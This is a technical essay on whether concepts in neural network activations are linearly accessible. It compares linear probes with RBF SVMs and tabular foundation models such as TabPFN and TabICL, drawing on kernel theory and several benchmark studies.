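El Karoui's theorem describes the kernel matrix rather than a classifier's errors. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) prove a result about prediction error for data spread uniformly over a sphere in *d* dimensions and kernels that can be any function of the inner product. This includes the RBF kernel, because the distance between two points on a sphere depends only on their inner product.

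They show that with fewer than about *d*² examples, no kernel method of this kind can have a lower squared error than the best linear function, and with fewer than about *d*³, none can beat the best quadratic function. The result allows the kernel to change with *d*, so no choice of γ avoids these limits. The limits also hold however the method weights the training examples, so they apply to the SVM.

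The proof treats the kernel method as a two-layer neural network. A kernel method sums one function per training example, just as the network sums the outputs of its neurons, so each training example acts like a neuron whose incoming weights point in a random direction. Ghorbani and colleagues show that a network with too few of these random neurons cannot represent the quadratic part of a function, so a kernel method with too few training examples cannot represent it either.

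For 768 columns, *d*² is 589,824, while the largest training sets in SWORDBENCH have 1,000 photographs, or about *d*^1.04. XOR involves only two columns, but this doesn't help the SVM, because the RBF kernel treats all directions alike and the SVM would have to find those two among the 768.

Ghorbani and colleagues also simulated the problem with a network of random neurons, which approximates a kernel method. The target was the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. In 20, 30, 50 and 100 dimensions, the network did no better than always predicting the same number. The failure comes from the method, because a two-layer network with roughly as many neurons as dimensions can represent this function well if its weights are chosen to suit it. A comparison of linear and kernel probes would miss this nonlinear structure.

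The theorem describes what happens as *d* grows and does not specify the constants, so 590,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a threshold. The theorem also concerns squared error, and a probe can have a large squared error and still classify most examples correctly.

### When the activations have fewer effective dimensions

These results may not apply to probes, mainly because activations are not spread evenly over a sphere. El Karoui notes that data vectors in models like his all have nearly the same length and are almost perpendicular to each other, which may not be true of real data. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the data lie close to a subspace with *d*₁ dimensions, *d*₁ may matter rather than *d*. By that reasoning, if activations vary mainly along 30 directions, the classifier would need on the order of 900 examples, which most probing datasets have.

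*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) develops this idea by showing that kernel methods need less data when the inputs have the same low-dimensional structure as the function to be learned. It also proposes that image classification has this structure. In its experiments, certain perturbations of the training data harmed kernel methods much more than neural networks, which supports the proposal.

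To find nonlinear structure with little data, an RBF SVM needs the activations to vary mostly along a few directions and the concept to depend on those same directions. For example, if faces vary mostly in pose and lighting, the SVM can find a curved boundary between poses. But it may miss a nonlinear encoding of glasses in directions with much smaller variance.

A researcher can check the first part by measuring the variance of the activations along each of their principal components. If these variances are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

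PR = (Σ *v*ᵢ)² / Σ *v*ᵢ²

It equals the number of components if all the variances are equal, and it is close to 1 if one component dominates. It also has a direct connection to the kernel. For normally distributed activations, the standard deviation of the squared distances, divided by their mean, is √(2/PR). With the default γ in scikit-learn and centred columns, this determines how much the exponent varies:

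| Participation ratio | Exponent in the kernel |
| --- | --- |
| 768 | −2 ± 0.10 |
| 100 | −2 ± 0.28 |
| 25 | −2 ± 0.57 |
| 3.25 | −2 ± 1.57 |

In the table's last row, some pairs of data rows are far more similar than others, and the kernel is strongly curved. That row comes from a real network, TabPFNv2, which is a pretrained transformer for tables. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) measured the network's activations. The last layer outputs 192 numbers, but across 49 datasets the participation ratio averaged only 3.25. The effective rank, which gives more weight to small components, averaged 25. These figures don't carry over to image or language models, so a researcher should measure the spectrum of the layer she is probing.

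### Tests of the SVM before trusting it

If the data has many low-variance directions, the researcher can apply principal component analysis (PCA) before the kernel. She fits PCA on the training rows and uses validation data to choose whether to keep the first 10, 30 or 100 components. Removing hundreds of noisy directions makes the distances between points more informative, so a nonlinear pattern in the high-variance components becomes easier to find.

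PCA ranks directions by variance without using the labels, so it can discard the direction that encodes the concept. Suppose the activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along each of 32 directions, and the presence or absence of glasses shifts them by 1 or −1 along a 33rd direction that has no other variation. A linear probe can separate the classes perfectly on the full activations, but keeping only 32 principal components removes the glasses direction and leaves every probe at chance accuracy. Even without PCA, a difference in glasses adds only 4 to a typical squared distance of 6,400, so an RBF SVM has trouble learning a concept that a linear probe can classify easily.

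Biloš and colleagues give an example where PCA helped a different classifier, TabPFNv2. On the hill-valley dataset, it scored 0.593 on the original 100 columns, 0.934 on the first ten components, and 0.914 on all 100 components. Keeping all the components only rotates the data, so most of the improvement must have come from the new axes. An RBF SVM would gain nothing from this, because rotation leaves the distances between points unchanged.

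Learning curves are another common check, but they can be misleading for kernel methods. In the theory of Ghorbani and colleagues, the error drops when the number of examples reaches about *d*, *d*² or *d*³ and stays nearly level in between. An error curve that is flat from 500 to 1,000 photographs could therefore still drop sharply with many more photographs.

A planted label tests the SVM more directly. The researcher keeps the real activations but labels an example positive when two chosen components have the same sign, which creates an XOR problem with a known answer. She then trains the SVM with the usual number of examples and tuning. If it can't learn the planted label, its failure to beat a linear probe on glasses is no evidence against a similar nonlinear encoding. She should try small components as well as large ones, because the SVM may succeed only on the large ones.

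Another option is an adaptive kernel method such as xRFM, which doesn't assume that all directions are equally important.

### An upper bound below the linear probe

An appendix by Biloš and colleagues contains an extreme example of an RBF SVM failing as an upper bound. They froze TabPFNv2 and trained new classifiers on the activations of its top layer. They used ten datasets and a single random seed, and measured accuracy on held-out rows:

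| Classifier | Input | Mean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | All activations | 0.719 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | All activations | 0.695 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | All activations | 0.591 |
| Neural network, three hidden layers | All activations | 0.601 |
| Neural network, four hidden layers | All activations | 0.587 |
| RBF SVM | 32 principal components | 0.406 |

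The SVM scored only slightly above the 0.33 expected from guessing, and 31 points below the linear probe that it would normally be used to check. A researcher who had trained only these two probes would have measured a reversed gap of −0.31.

Kernel flattening in high dimensions does not explain this result. A flattened kernel makes an SVM behave like a linear probe on the same inputs, so the two should perform about equally well. This layer's participation ratio is also too low for the kernel to flatten.

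Biloš and colleagues suggest that PCA followed by the kernel fails to preserve the useful directions. Their experiment can't show which step is responsible, because they trained neither a linear probe on the 32 components nor an RBF SVM on all the activations. If the linear probe had also scored around 0.4, PCA would be the likely cause, whereas a score around 0.7 would mean the problem lay with the kernel or its settings. The appendix doesn't report *C*, γ or how the activations were scaled.

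The scores on three individual datasets suggest that the SVM failed in a more basic way, by giving the same answer for every row. On iris, which has three equally common species of flower, it scored 0.333. On a breast cancer dataset it scored 0.368, close to the 37% of tumours that are malignant, although always predicting "benign" would have scored about 0.63. On a dataset of blood donors it scored 0.760, the share of the larger class.

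An RBF SVM's output is close to the constant *b* when new rows are far from all its support vectors, because each support vector then contributes almost nothing. This could easily happen with TabPFNv2, which receives some rows with their labels and predicts the labels of the others. Biloš and colleagues describe their usual method as training probes on the labelled rows and testing them on the unlabelled ones. If the labels affect the activations, the two kinds of row may lie in different parts of the activation space. A linear probe can still work if the shift between them is perpendicular to its weights, but an RBF SVM depends on distances in every direction. Comparing the distances within and between the two groups would test this explanation.

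The results don't establish Biloš and colleagues' conclusion that the top layer contains no nonlinear class structure beyond what a linear classifier recovers. The SVM's failure is no evidence about the layer, and some of the neural networks beat the linear probe. On balance-scale, a dataset about which way a scale tips, the network with one hidden layer scored 0.768 against the linear probe's 0.664. On iris, the network with three hidden layers scored 0.967 against 0.667, though the other three networks only matched the linear probe. With one seed and small test sets, these differences may be partly luck, but there could still be a real gap on some datasets.

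## TabPFN as an automatic nonlinear baseline

An RBF SVM can miss nonlinear structure if *C*, γ or the scaling is poorly chosen. TabPFN is a nonlinear probe that doesn't require the researcher to make those choices. It is a transformer that takes a whole table as input, containing the activations and labels of the training photographs and the activations of a new photograph. It outputs the probability that the new photograph shows glasses. Its weights stay the same for every table, so the researcher doesn't need to train anything. Hollmann and colleagues published the first version in 2023, and the company Prior Labs now develops it.

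TabPFN is a useful addition to the other nonlinear probes, but its score is not a reliable upper bound on how well a nonlinear classifier can do on activations. It was built for tables whose columns are separate variables, such as age and income, and a layer's activations are quite different from that kind of data.

### Pretraining on invented tables

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a program that generates the tables for pretraining. The program randomly chooses the number of rows and columns, then generates a random causal graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. For each row, it assigns random numbers to the nodes without causes, then follows the arrows to compute every other node from its causes and some noise. It then picks some nodes as the visible columns and another as the label.

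Suppose that *A* and *B* are random numbers, *C* is *A*² plus noise, and the label is positive when *B* + *C* is above 1. If the table contains *B* and *C*, a straight line separates the classes perfectly. If it contains *A* and *B*, the best boundary is a parabola, and the classes overlap around it because of the noise. The same graph can therefore produce a linear or a nonlinear problem, depending on which variables the table contains.

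During pretraining, the transformer receives a table with some of its labels missing and outputs probabilities for them. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss on those labels, then moves on to another table. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens of entirely synthetic tabular data.

### Why this approximates Bayesian prediction

The program that generates the tables defines a prior, meaning a probability for every causal model *m* before anyone has seen any data. Given labelled rows *D* and a new row *x*, a Bayesian predictor weighs each causal model by how probable the labelled rows make it:

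*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σₘ *p*(*y* | *x*, *m*) · *p*(*m* | *D*)

Suppose a prior contains only two models, one linear and one XOR. Given the labelled rows, the linear model has a probability of 0.9 and the XOR model 0.1. The linear model gives the new row a 0.8 chance of a positive label, and the XOR model gives it 0.2. The Bayesian prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

Training pushes the transformer toward the same answer, although the transformer never computes this sum explicitly. Among all the synthetic tables that contain exactly these labelled rows and this new row, the new row's label is positive 74% of the time. Predicting that frequency gives the lowest average log loss, so a transformer that minimized its training loss perfectly would output 0.74.

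If TabPFN did this exactly, no classifier given the same rows could have a lower average log loss on tables from the prior. A linear probe could not beat it on average, so it would serve as the upper bound a researcher needs. But the guarantee holds only on average, so a probe could still do better on an individual table, and TabPFN could do badly on tables that the prior makes very unlikely. Even a perfect Bayesian predictor can fall short of the best possible accuracy *A*∗, because reaching *A*∗ can require knowing the true distribution, and the predictor has only a thousand photographs.

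### Predicting by comparison with labelled rows

The first version of TabPFN turned each table row into one vector and added a vector for its label (Ye, Liu and Chao, 2025, *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*). Attention layers then passed information among the training rows and from them to each new row. TabPFNv2 instead gives every cell its own vector and alternates between attention across rows and attention across columns. A new row has no label, so v2 puts a placeholder where the label would be and reads its prediction from that position.

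TabPFN-3 returns to one vector per row. It follows the design of TabICL, a competing transformer by Qu and colleagues that was also pretrained on synthetic tables. One stage summarizes the distribution of values in each column, another compresses each row into a vector, and a final stage compares the rows.

Biloš and colleagues investigated how these models reach their predictions on 49 datasets. For TabPFNv2, they weighted the labels of the training rows by the attention weights at a late layer. This vote had an accuracy of 0.804, against 0.854 for the full model, and its probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.89. When they replaced the attention weights at that layer with equal ones, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always predicting the most common class. The vote matches the model best on two-class problems, which are the usual case for a probe.

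In its last step, TabPFN-3 predicts a weighted average of the training labels, Σ *a*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is the label of training row *i* and the weights *a*ᵢ are positive and sum to 1. An RBF SVM also sums weighted contributions from training rows, but it measures similarity with a fixed function of distance. TabPFN computes similarity from the whole table, so if only two of ten columns matter, it can in principle learn to ignore the rest.

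TabICLv2 works differently. Biloš and colleagues could reproduce nearly all its accuracy (0.854 versus 0.864) by averaging the final vectors of each class and assigning a new row to the class with the nearest average. With two classes, the boundary under this rule is flat in the space of final vectors. If the boundary is curved in the space of the original activations, the curvature comes from the layers that computed those vectors.

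A learned similarity can capture patterns that plain distance misses. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) tested TabPFNv2 on tables of ten binary columns, where the label depended on whether the number of ones was odd or even (XOR extended to ten columns). With 127 of the 1,024 possible rows as training data, TabPFNv2 predicted the others with over 99% accuracy. A classifier that relied on plain distance would do badly on this task, because changing any one column flips the label, so every row's closest possible neighbours have the opposite label. However, the pattern in this test was aligned with the columns, and every column was relevant.

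### No tuning to match

Gao and colleagues found that tuning the penalty of a linear probe could remove an apparent gap of several points. Nonlinear probes need tuning too, so researchers have to decide what counts as equal tuning effort when the linear probe has a single penalty and the nonlinear probe has a grid of settings. With TabPFN, they can use the default settings.

These defaults work well on ordinary tables. Ye and colleagues compared TabPFNv2 with 26 other methods on 261 small and medium-sized datasets. Without any tuning, TabPFNv2 was the most accurate on about 25% of them. The runner-up was the most accurate on 14%, even though the other methods had 100 rounds of tuning on each dataset. McCarter argues that working without tuning matters most when there is little data. A neural network trained from scratch might do better with the right learning rate, but searching for one on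 a few hundred examples risks overfitting.

"Hyperparameter-free" is still misleading, because Prior Labs tuned the hyperparameters in advance. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a search over about 50 settings of the architecture, the training and the synthetic data. The team trained roughly 100 models, used TabPFNv2 to predict how 10,000 other configurations would perform, and trained the promising ones in full. The team evaluated the models on tabular problems, so the defaults may not suit an image model's activations.

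The linear probe still needs tuning even when the nonlinear probe is automatic. If a researcher compares TabPFN with logistic regression at its default penalty, she may find the same kind of false gap as before.

### Columns unlike those in the synthetic tables

In a causal table, each column is a variable, and a few of them may determine the label. A table of activations from a layer of an image model has hundreds of similar continuous columns, and a concept's direction may involve all of them. Prior Labs has no reason to make such tables common in TabPFN's prior. The company also released a variant of TabPFN-2.5 fine-tuned on 43 real datasets, but those were ordinary tables too.

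McCarter tested the first version of TabPFN on images by treating each pixel as a column. On handwritten digits, it was competitive with very small training sets but came last with 300 and 1,000 images, where an SVM did well. TabPFNv2 ranked in the middle. Like activations, pixels form hundreds of similar columns, though the two differ in other ways. On this task, TabPFN was expected to be the stronger classifier but would have been a poor upper bound on accuracy.

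The first version also had trouble with a single column along which the labels alternated in a regular pattern. McCarter found no sign that TabPFN detected the repetition, and its predictions drifted towards 0.5 as the number of cycles grew. Prior Labs acknowledges that TabPFN-2.5 still had trouble with rapid oscillations and reports that a change to the synthetic data fixed this in TabPFN-3. If a network encoded a concept as an alternating pattern like this, an early version of TabPFN might show no gap between the probes, while a later version might show a large gap on the same activations and labels.

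For this reason McCarter attributes his results to one file of weights rather than to TabPFN as a method. Since then the classifier has grown from 7 million parameters in version 2 to 220 million in version 3.5, and the developers have changed its architecture and its prior. The choice of weights is the most important setting of a TabPFN nonlinear probe, and a paper that reports only "we used TabPFN" omits it.

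### Limits on rows and columns

Each version has a recommended table size. The figures for v2 are from its original paper, as reported by Ye and colleagues. The figures for 2.5 and 3 come from the reports that introduced them, and the last row comes from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

| Version | Maximum rows | Maximum columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFNv2 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
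| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The layers that researchers probe range from 768 numbers in common image models to 8,192 in language models with about 70 billion parameters. Even the narrowest is too wide for TabPFN v2. A layer with 4,096 numbers is too wide for TabPFN-2.5, and one with 8,192 is too wide for TabPFN-3.5. TabPFN-3 accepts a layer with 8,192 numbers only with about 1,000 rows.

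These limits are the range the developers tested, and the software may accept larger tables. The reports also give different limits for TabPFN-3. The one on TabPFN-3.5 lists a million rows and 2,000 columns, without the trade-off between the two. The trade-off arises because TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a fixed-size vector before it compares rows. Prior Labs warns that this can become a bottleneck when a table has very many rows and columns.

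On data that exceeds its limits, TabPFN can perform worse than a linear classifier. Ye and colleagues tested TabPFNv2 on 18 datasets with at least 2,000 columns. Its average rank was 3.36, against 2.27 for logistic regression (lower is better). Its mean accuracy rose substantially when they ran it on four random subsets of the columns and combined the predictions, so the columns contained more usable information than TabPFNv2 could extract from all of them at once.

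McCarter found a smaller deficit with the first version of TabPFN on gene-expression data. The dataset had 57 tissue samples and 22,283 columns, above that version's limit of 100 columns, so TabPFN had to work on subsets of them. It clearly beat an SVM and came close to logistic regression but did not beat it. McCarter couldn't repeat the test with v2 because it ran out of memory.

Newer versions of TabPFN may do better. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3, averaged over 32 runs, achieved the best score on six datasets with 102 to 322 rows and 1,117 to 22,215 columns. The company ran these tests itself on mostly biomedical data, and its discussion focuses on tree-based methods, which overfit such tables easily. A probing study needs a comparison with a well-tuned linear classifier.

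The evidence for TabPFN-3.5 on image features has a similar gap. Prior Labs' benchmark combines ordinary columns with features from DINOv3, an image model, but first reduces those features to 30 principal components. TabPFN-3.5 did very well in that test, but the result doesn't show how it would handle the full activations.

### Preprocessing and averaging inside the classifier

A call to TabPFN runs the transformer several times and averages the results. Each run, which Prior Labs calls an estimator, receives a differently prepared copy of the table. In TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3, some copies have rescaled columns with softened extremes, and others have quantile-transformed columns, which depend on each value's rank within its column. Some estimators also receive extra columns from a singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA. TabPFNv2 adds a fingerprint to each row to tell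 duplicates apart, and McCarter found that its predictions with this default setup were oddly bumpy.

The averaging substantially changes the predictions. McCarter gave the first version of TabPFN a few points in a plane, each with its own class. A single run divided the plane into scattered regions that made little sense. Averaging 32 runs produced predictions resembling those of a classifier that gives each location the class of its nearest training point.

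Preprocessing can create a gap between the probes. If an activation is usually near zero but occasionally enormous, logistic regression on the raw values may make poor use of it, while TabPFN can use the ranks. The ranks are a nonlinear function of the activation, so TabPFN's higher score does reflect a nonlinearity, but the cause may be one badly scaled column rather than a concept that the network encodes along a curve. The researcher can check by giving the linear probe the same transformed columns. If the gap disappears, the concept was linear apart from the scaling.

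Splitting the columns across estimators can hide a gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers. By default, each TabPFN-3 estimator uses at most 200 columns, and the software rotates through the columns so that each appears at least once. Covering 768 columns takes at least four estimators, and covering 8,192 takes at least 41. The default is eight estimators, though the open-source version automatically raises this number for wide tables.

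A concept that lies along one direction can still be detected well when each estimator gets only some of the columns, because each gets part of the direction and the average combines the parts. But an estimator needs both columns to detect an XOR pattern between them. If the software drew 200 of 768 columns at random, a given pair would appear together in about 7% of estimators, and with eight estimators more than half of all pairs would never appear together. With 8,192 columns, the 7% falls to about 0.06%. An XOR pattern between two directions that each involve all the columns would be easier to detect, since every subset contains a noisy version of both. The extra columns from the singular value decomposition may also help, but they mainly capture directions with high variance.

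Prior Labs found that, with the same number of estimators, the fine-tuned version of TabPFN-2.5 can slightly outperform TabPFN-3 on very wide tables. The company suggests that one reason is TabPFN-2.5's higher limit of 500 columns per estimator.

TabPFN-3.5 no longer needs quantile transformations or extra columns from a singular value decomposition. The network now receives each value's rank in its column, along with the standardized value. By default, TabPFN-3.5 still averages eight estimators, each with a different permutation of the table. Its "Thinking" mode does more computation for each prediction, but Prior Labs keeps the details secret, so a researcher who used its performance as a ceiling could not say what kind of classifier had achieved it.

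### Rotating the activations

Suppose we apply the same rotation *Q* to every activation vector *h*, so that each new column of the dataset is a mixture of the old ones. If we also replace a linear probe's weight vector *w* with *Qw*, its scores and the length of *w* stay the same. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty therefore makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, and so does an RBF SVM. Neither result holds if we standardize the columns after the rotation. The best possible accuracy and the best linear accuracy also stay the same, so the rotation can't change the true gap between them.

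The choice of axes can change TabPFN's score. TabPFN rescales and embeds columns separately, and its pretraining gives it a prior that each column is likely to be a meaningful variable. On the hill-valley dataset, rotating the columns onto their principal components alone raised TabPFNv2's accuracy by 32 points. This is one dataset, and its columns are successive points on a curve rather than activations, but it shows that the choice of axes can lower a TabPFN score by that much.

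The order of the columns matters much less. Biloš and colleagues removed the part of TabPFNv2 that tells columns apart by their position. This made its predictions independent of certain reorderings and did not change its accuracy on their benchmark. Unlike rotation, reordering does not mix values from different columns.

A researcher can measure the problem by running TabPFN on the original activations, on their principal components and on several random rotations. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, at least some of the scores are below the best possible accuracy. She could use validation data to choose the best rotation, but then TabPFN would have a setting to tune. Tests with a planted XOR label should place the pattern along random directions as well as along single columns, because TabPFN's parity result suggests it has an advantage when the pattern lies along single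 columns.

### Frozen features from many kinds of network

The largest test of a tabular foundation model on network activations is in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (Lafrance, 2026). It covers 95 datasets: 60 are ordinary tables, and the other 35 include images, sound, speech, text, molecules, time series and a few more tables. In 18 of these 35, the columns are activations from a frozen neural network such as DINOv2 or CLIP. Lafrance used TabICL instead of TabPFN because it was similarly accurate and needed about a third of the compute.

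He compared his method with the strongest of several simpler classifiers on the same features. For activations from large pretrained networks, the strongest was logistic regression with 30 rounds of tuning. For most other features, the main comparison was with XGBoost (a popular method that combines many decision trees), given 50 rounds of tuning.

On 30 of the 35 datasets, Lafrance's method gained almost nothing over the best competitor. On the other five, the average gain was 12.6 points. Four of those five used hand-designed summaries of sound recordings rather than activations. The fifth used activations from Wav2Vec2, a speech model, on city noises such as sirens and drilling, and there the method beat tuned logistic regression by 9.2 points. On the other 17 sets of activations, the difference was close to zero.

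This is weaker support for linear accessibility than it looks, because the method adds a trained neural network to the pretrained classifier. For each table with more than 30 columns, Lafrance first trains a four-layer network on the labels. The network maps the examples of each class towards a fixed direction, with the directions for different classes as far apart as possible. He then classifies the mapped examples with either TabICL or logistic regression.

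The division into 30 and 5 also seems to rely on the pipeline variant that scored best on the test data. One of the five gains is 9.6 points on spoken commands, yet the variant that Lafrance chose with validation data lost to the baseline there. Choosing the variant on test data inflates the five gains, but it also makes the near-ties more convincing, because the pipeline did not clearly beat the baseline even with this advantage.

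Lafrance also reports results without the trained network. The table below counts the datasets on which each method beat the strongest tuned baseline or came within one point of it. The logistic regression in the table was not tuned for each dataset.

| Features | Datasets | Full pipeline | TabICL on raw features | Logistic regression on raw features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image activations | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
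| Text activations | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sound activations | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Molecule activations | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Speech (one set of activations, one hand-designed) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-designed sound features | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Time-series statistics | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary tables | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

TabICL matched or beat the best baseline on all 22 time-series statistics, while logistic regression never did. This is good evidence that TabICL can find nonlinear structure in a small table of meaningful columns. It had no such advantage on activations, where, across the first four rows, it kept up with the baseline on 11 of 17 datasets and logistic regression did so on 13.

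If activations were simply linear, an ideal nonlinear probe would tie with the linear one. On three of the six image datasets, TabICL finished more than a point behind the best baseline, so it fell short of the best achievable accuracy there. The cause may be the number of classes rather than the activations. Four of the six datasets have between 65 and 200 classes, and TabICLv2 needs a workaround for more than ten, whereas a probe for glasses has only two. Lafrance doesn't report which datasets TabICL fell behind on, so these results can't settle whether it would also fall behind on a yes-or-no concept.

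An earlier version of the study exaggerated the pipeline's advantage by using a weak baseline. Lafrance first compared his pipeline with an untuned linear probe and found gains of around 41 points on three sets of hand-designed sound features. After he added tuned competitors, the gains shrank to between 7 and 19 points. On one dataset of city noises, the untuned linear probe scored 0.55, tuned XGBoost about 0.90 and the pipeline about 0.97. Any good nonlinear classifier could achieve most of the pipeline's apparent gain, though the gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers remained large.

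On another of the three, a collection of short environmental sounds, the gain fell from about 36 points to 18. Lafrance attributes the general reduction to tuned XGBoost, but he lists tuned logistic regression as the strongest baseline for this dataset. Tuning the linear probe was apparently enough to halve the gain.

Averaging also matters for TabICL. Running it on eight permutations of the table instead of one raised its score on raw features by 1.4 points on average and by 8 points at most. A researcher who turned averaging off to save time could lose a nonlinear advantage of a few points without changing anything she considers a hyperparameter.

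## Comparisons on image and detector representations

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) objects to concept activation vectors on the grounds that a network can recognize animals without putting all the striped ones on one side of a flat boundary. Its example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras whose last layer computes one linear score per animal. The boundary between any two animals is then flat, so training has to make the four animals linearly separable, but the network gets no labels for stripes. If tigers and zebras end up at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, the network can recognize every animal even though stripes form an XOR pattern, which no flat boundary can separate.

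That arrangement is somewhat unlikely, because the corners of a square lie in one plane. If the four centres don't share a plane, a flat boundary can separate any two tight clusters from the other two. By Cover's count, a flat boundary could reproduce nearly every way of splitting 1,000 class centres into two groups in 768 dimensions. Real centres may lie close to a lower-dimensional space, and real clusters are spread out, so stripes could still be hard to separate. The example shows only that linear accessibility isn't guaranteed.

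Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region of activation space instead of a single direction. A point is in the region if its average kernel similarity to examples with the concept is higher than its average similarity to examples without it. Computing this requires every example, so in practice they fit a kernel SVM, which needs only the support vectors. They report that these classifiers describe how concepts are distributed in activation space substantially more accurately than linear ones.

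A region is less useful for steering because it provides no single vector to add or erase. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure a concept's importance for a class by the fraction of the class's examples that fall inside the region. If most photographs of zebras show grass, "grass" will get a high score for zebras even if the classifier doesn't use it to identify them.

Their objection concerns whether a flat boundary can separate the examples that define a concept, which it almost always can when there are few examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet-50, using 50 photographs with each object and 50 without. The probes separated the training photographs perfectly for all 148 objects, but averaged only 81% accuracy on held-out photographs. Researchers therefore have to compare a region with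 a direction on held-out data to find out whether the region is an improvement.

### Linear and nonlinear probes in SWORDBENCH

Zaigrajew and colleagues made this comparison with versions of DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP that all output 768 numbers. They probed 39 of the 40 CelebA attributes, leaving out "male" because their steering tests used it as the label to predict. They also used ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, and probed for dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers, which can appear beside the lesion.

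For each linear SVM and logistic regression, they tried 20 penalty strengths and kept the one with the best AUC on validation data taken from the training set. For the RBF SVM, they standardized the columns and used cross-validation to choose among 105 combinations of *C* and γ. They ran TabPFN 2.5 without tuning. This version accepts up to 2,000 columns, enough for the 768 used here.

The table gives the average AUC over attributes. The "sparse" column gives results for logistic regression on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Zaigrajew and colleagues convert the regression weights back into a direction in the original space before scoring it.

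| Activations | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Sparse | RBF SVM | TabPFN-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, DINOv2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA, SigLIP | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ISIC, DINOv2 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that the linear SVM and logistic regression match the nonlinear probes on all datasets, although they report average nonlinear AUCs only for these four cases. Since the averages agree to two decimal places, they differ by less than 0.01. Individual attributes could still have large gaps. If TabPFN beat the linear SVM by 0.2 on one of the 39 CelebA attributes and tied on the rest, their averages would differ by only 0.005.

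In these results, the choice of linear method matters more than the choice between linear and nonlinear methods. A researcher who used only the difference of means would have measured a gap of 0.05 in every row and might have concluded that the attributes were partly nonlinear. FastCAV and PatCAV, two other methods in the benchmark, would not have helped, because they produce the same direction as the difference of means when the classes are equally large. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the photographs from the average of those with the attribute, which gives half the difference of means.

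On several other datasets, the linear probe scores so high that a nonlinear probe could not measurably improve on it. A linear SVM has an average AUC of 1.00 for detecting added noise or blur in photographs on all three models. It also scores 1.00 on CLIP for detecting the backgrounds of animal photographs, such as water or snow. Zaigrajew and colleagues left the artificially altered images out of their statistical comparison because the scores were so close to 1, but these are the cases where it is most certain that a linear probe can read the concept.

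### Why the nonlinear probes may have had little chance

The CelebA result comes from probes trained on 1,000 photographs, or about 1.3 per dimension. With so little data, an RBF SVM can miss a curved boundary unless the activations vary mostly along a few directions. Even the linear SVM and logistic regression were still improving at 500 photographs per class. CelebA's training set has many more photographs, including 10,521 with glasses and 3,713 for the rarest attribute, "bald". Repeating the comparison with several thousand photographs per class would be a much better test of whether a gap appears between linear and nonlinear classifiers.

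The tuning of the RBF SVM also makes a tie with the linear probe likely. The smallest γ that Zaigrajew and colleagues tried was 0.0001, which gives an exponent of about −0.15 for a typical pair of standardized rows, so the kernel is close to linear. If the data are too sparse to reveal any curvature, cross-validation can choose this γ and produce an almost flat boundary. This helps prevent overfitting, but it means that an RBF SVM may tie with a linear probe because its own boundary is nearly linear. The selected values of γ would show how often this happened.

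ISIC has a different problem, because its test photographs come from a different distribution than its training photographs. In the training set, 81% of malignant lesions and 31% of benign ones appear with a ruler. In the test set, the figures are 8% and 86%. A probe that used signs of malignancy to predict whether a ruler was present would do well in training and badly in the test. The AUCs therefore depend on both how the layer encodes rulers and how well each probe generalizes despite this reversal.

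### Attributes that come with other attributes

Many CelebA attributes are also easy to predict from something else in the photograph. In the training set, 79% of people with glasses are male, against 39% of those without. A probe that detected only whether a face was male would therefore have an AUC of about 0.70 for glasses. Its AUC for goatees would be about 0.81, since 99.9% of people with goatees are male. If both a linear and a nonlinear probe pick up this signal, they will score similarly even if one is better at detecting the goatee itself.

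Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how much linear probes rely on such correlations. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses and collected photographs without horses that it misclassified as containing them. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these mistakes from ordinary photographs without horses. The second probe detected horses nearly as well as the first, although its training set contained none. Over the 148 objects, the first probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second 74%. The two probes' directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 would mean they were identical, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

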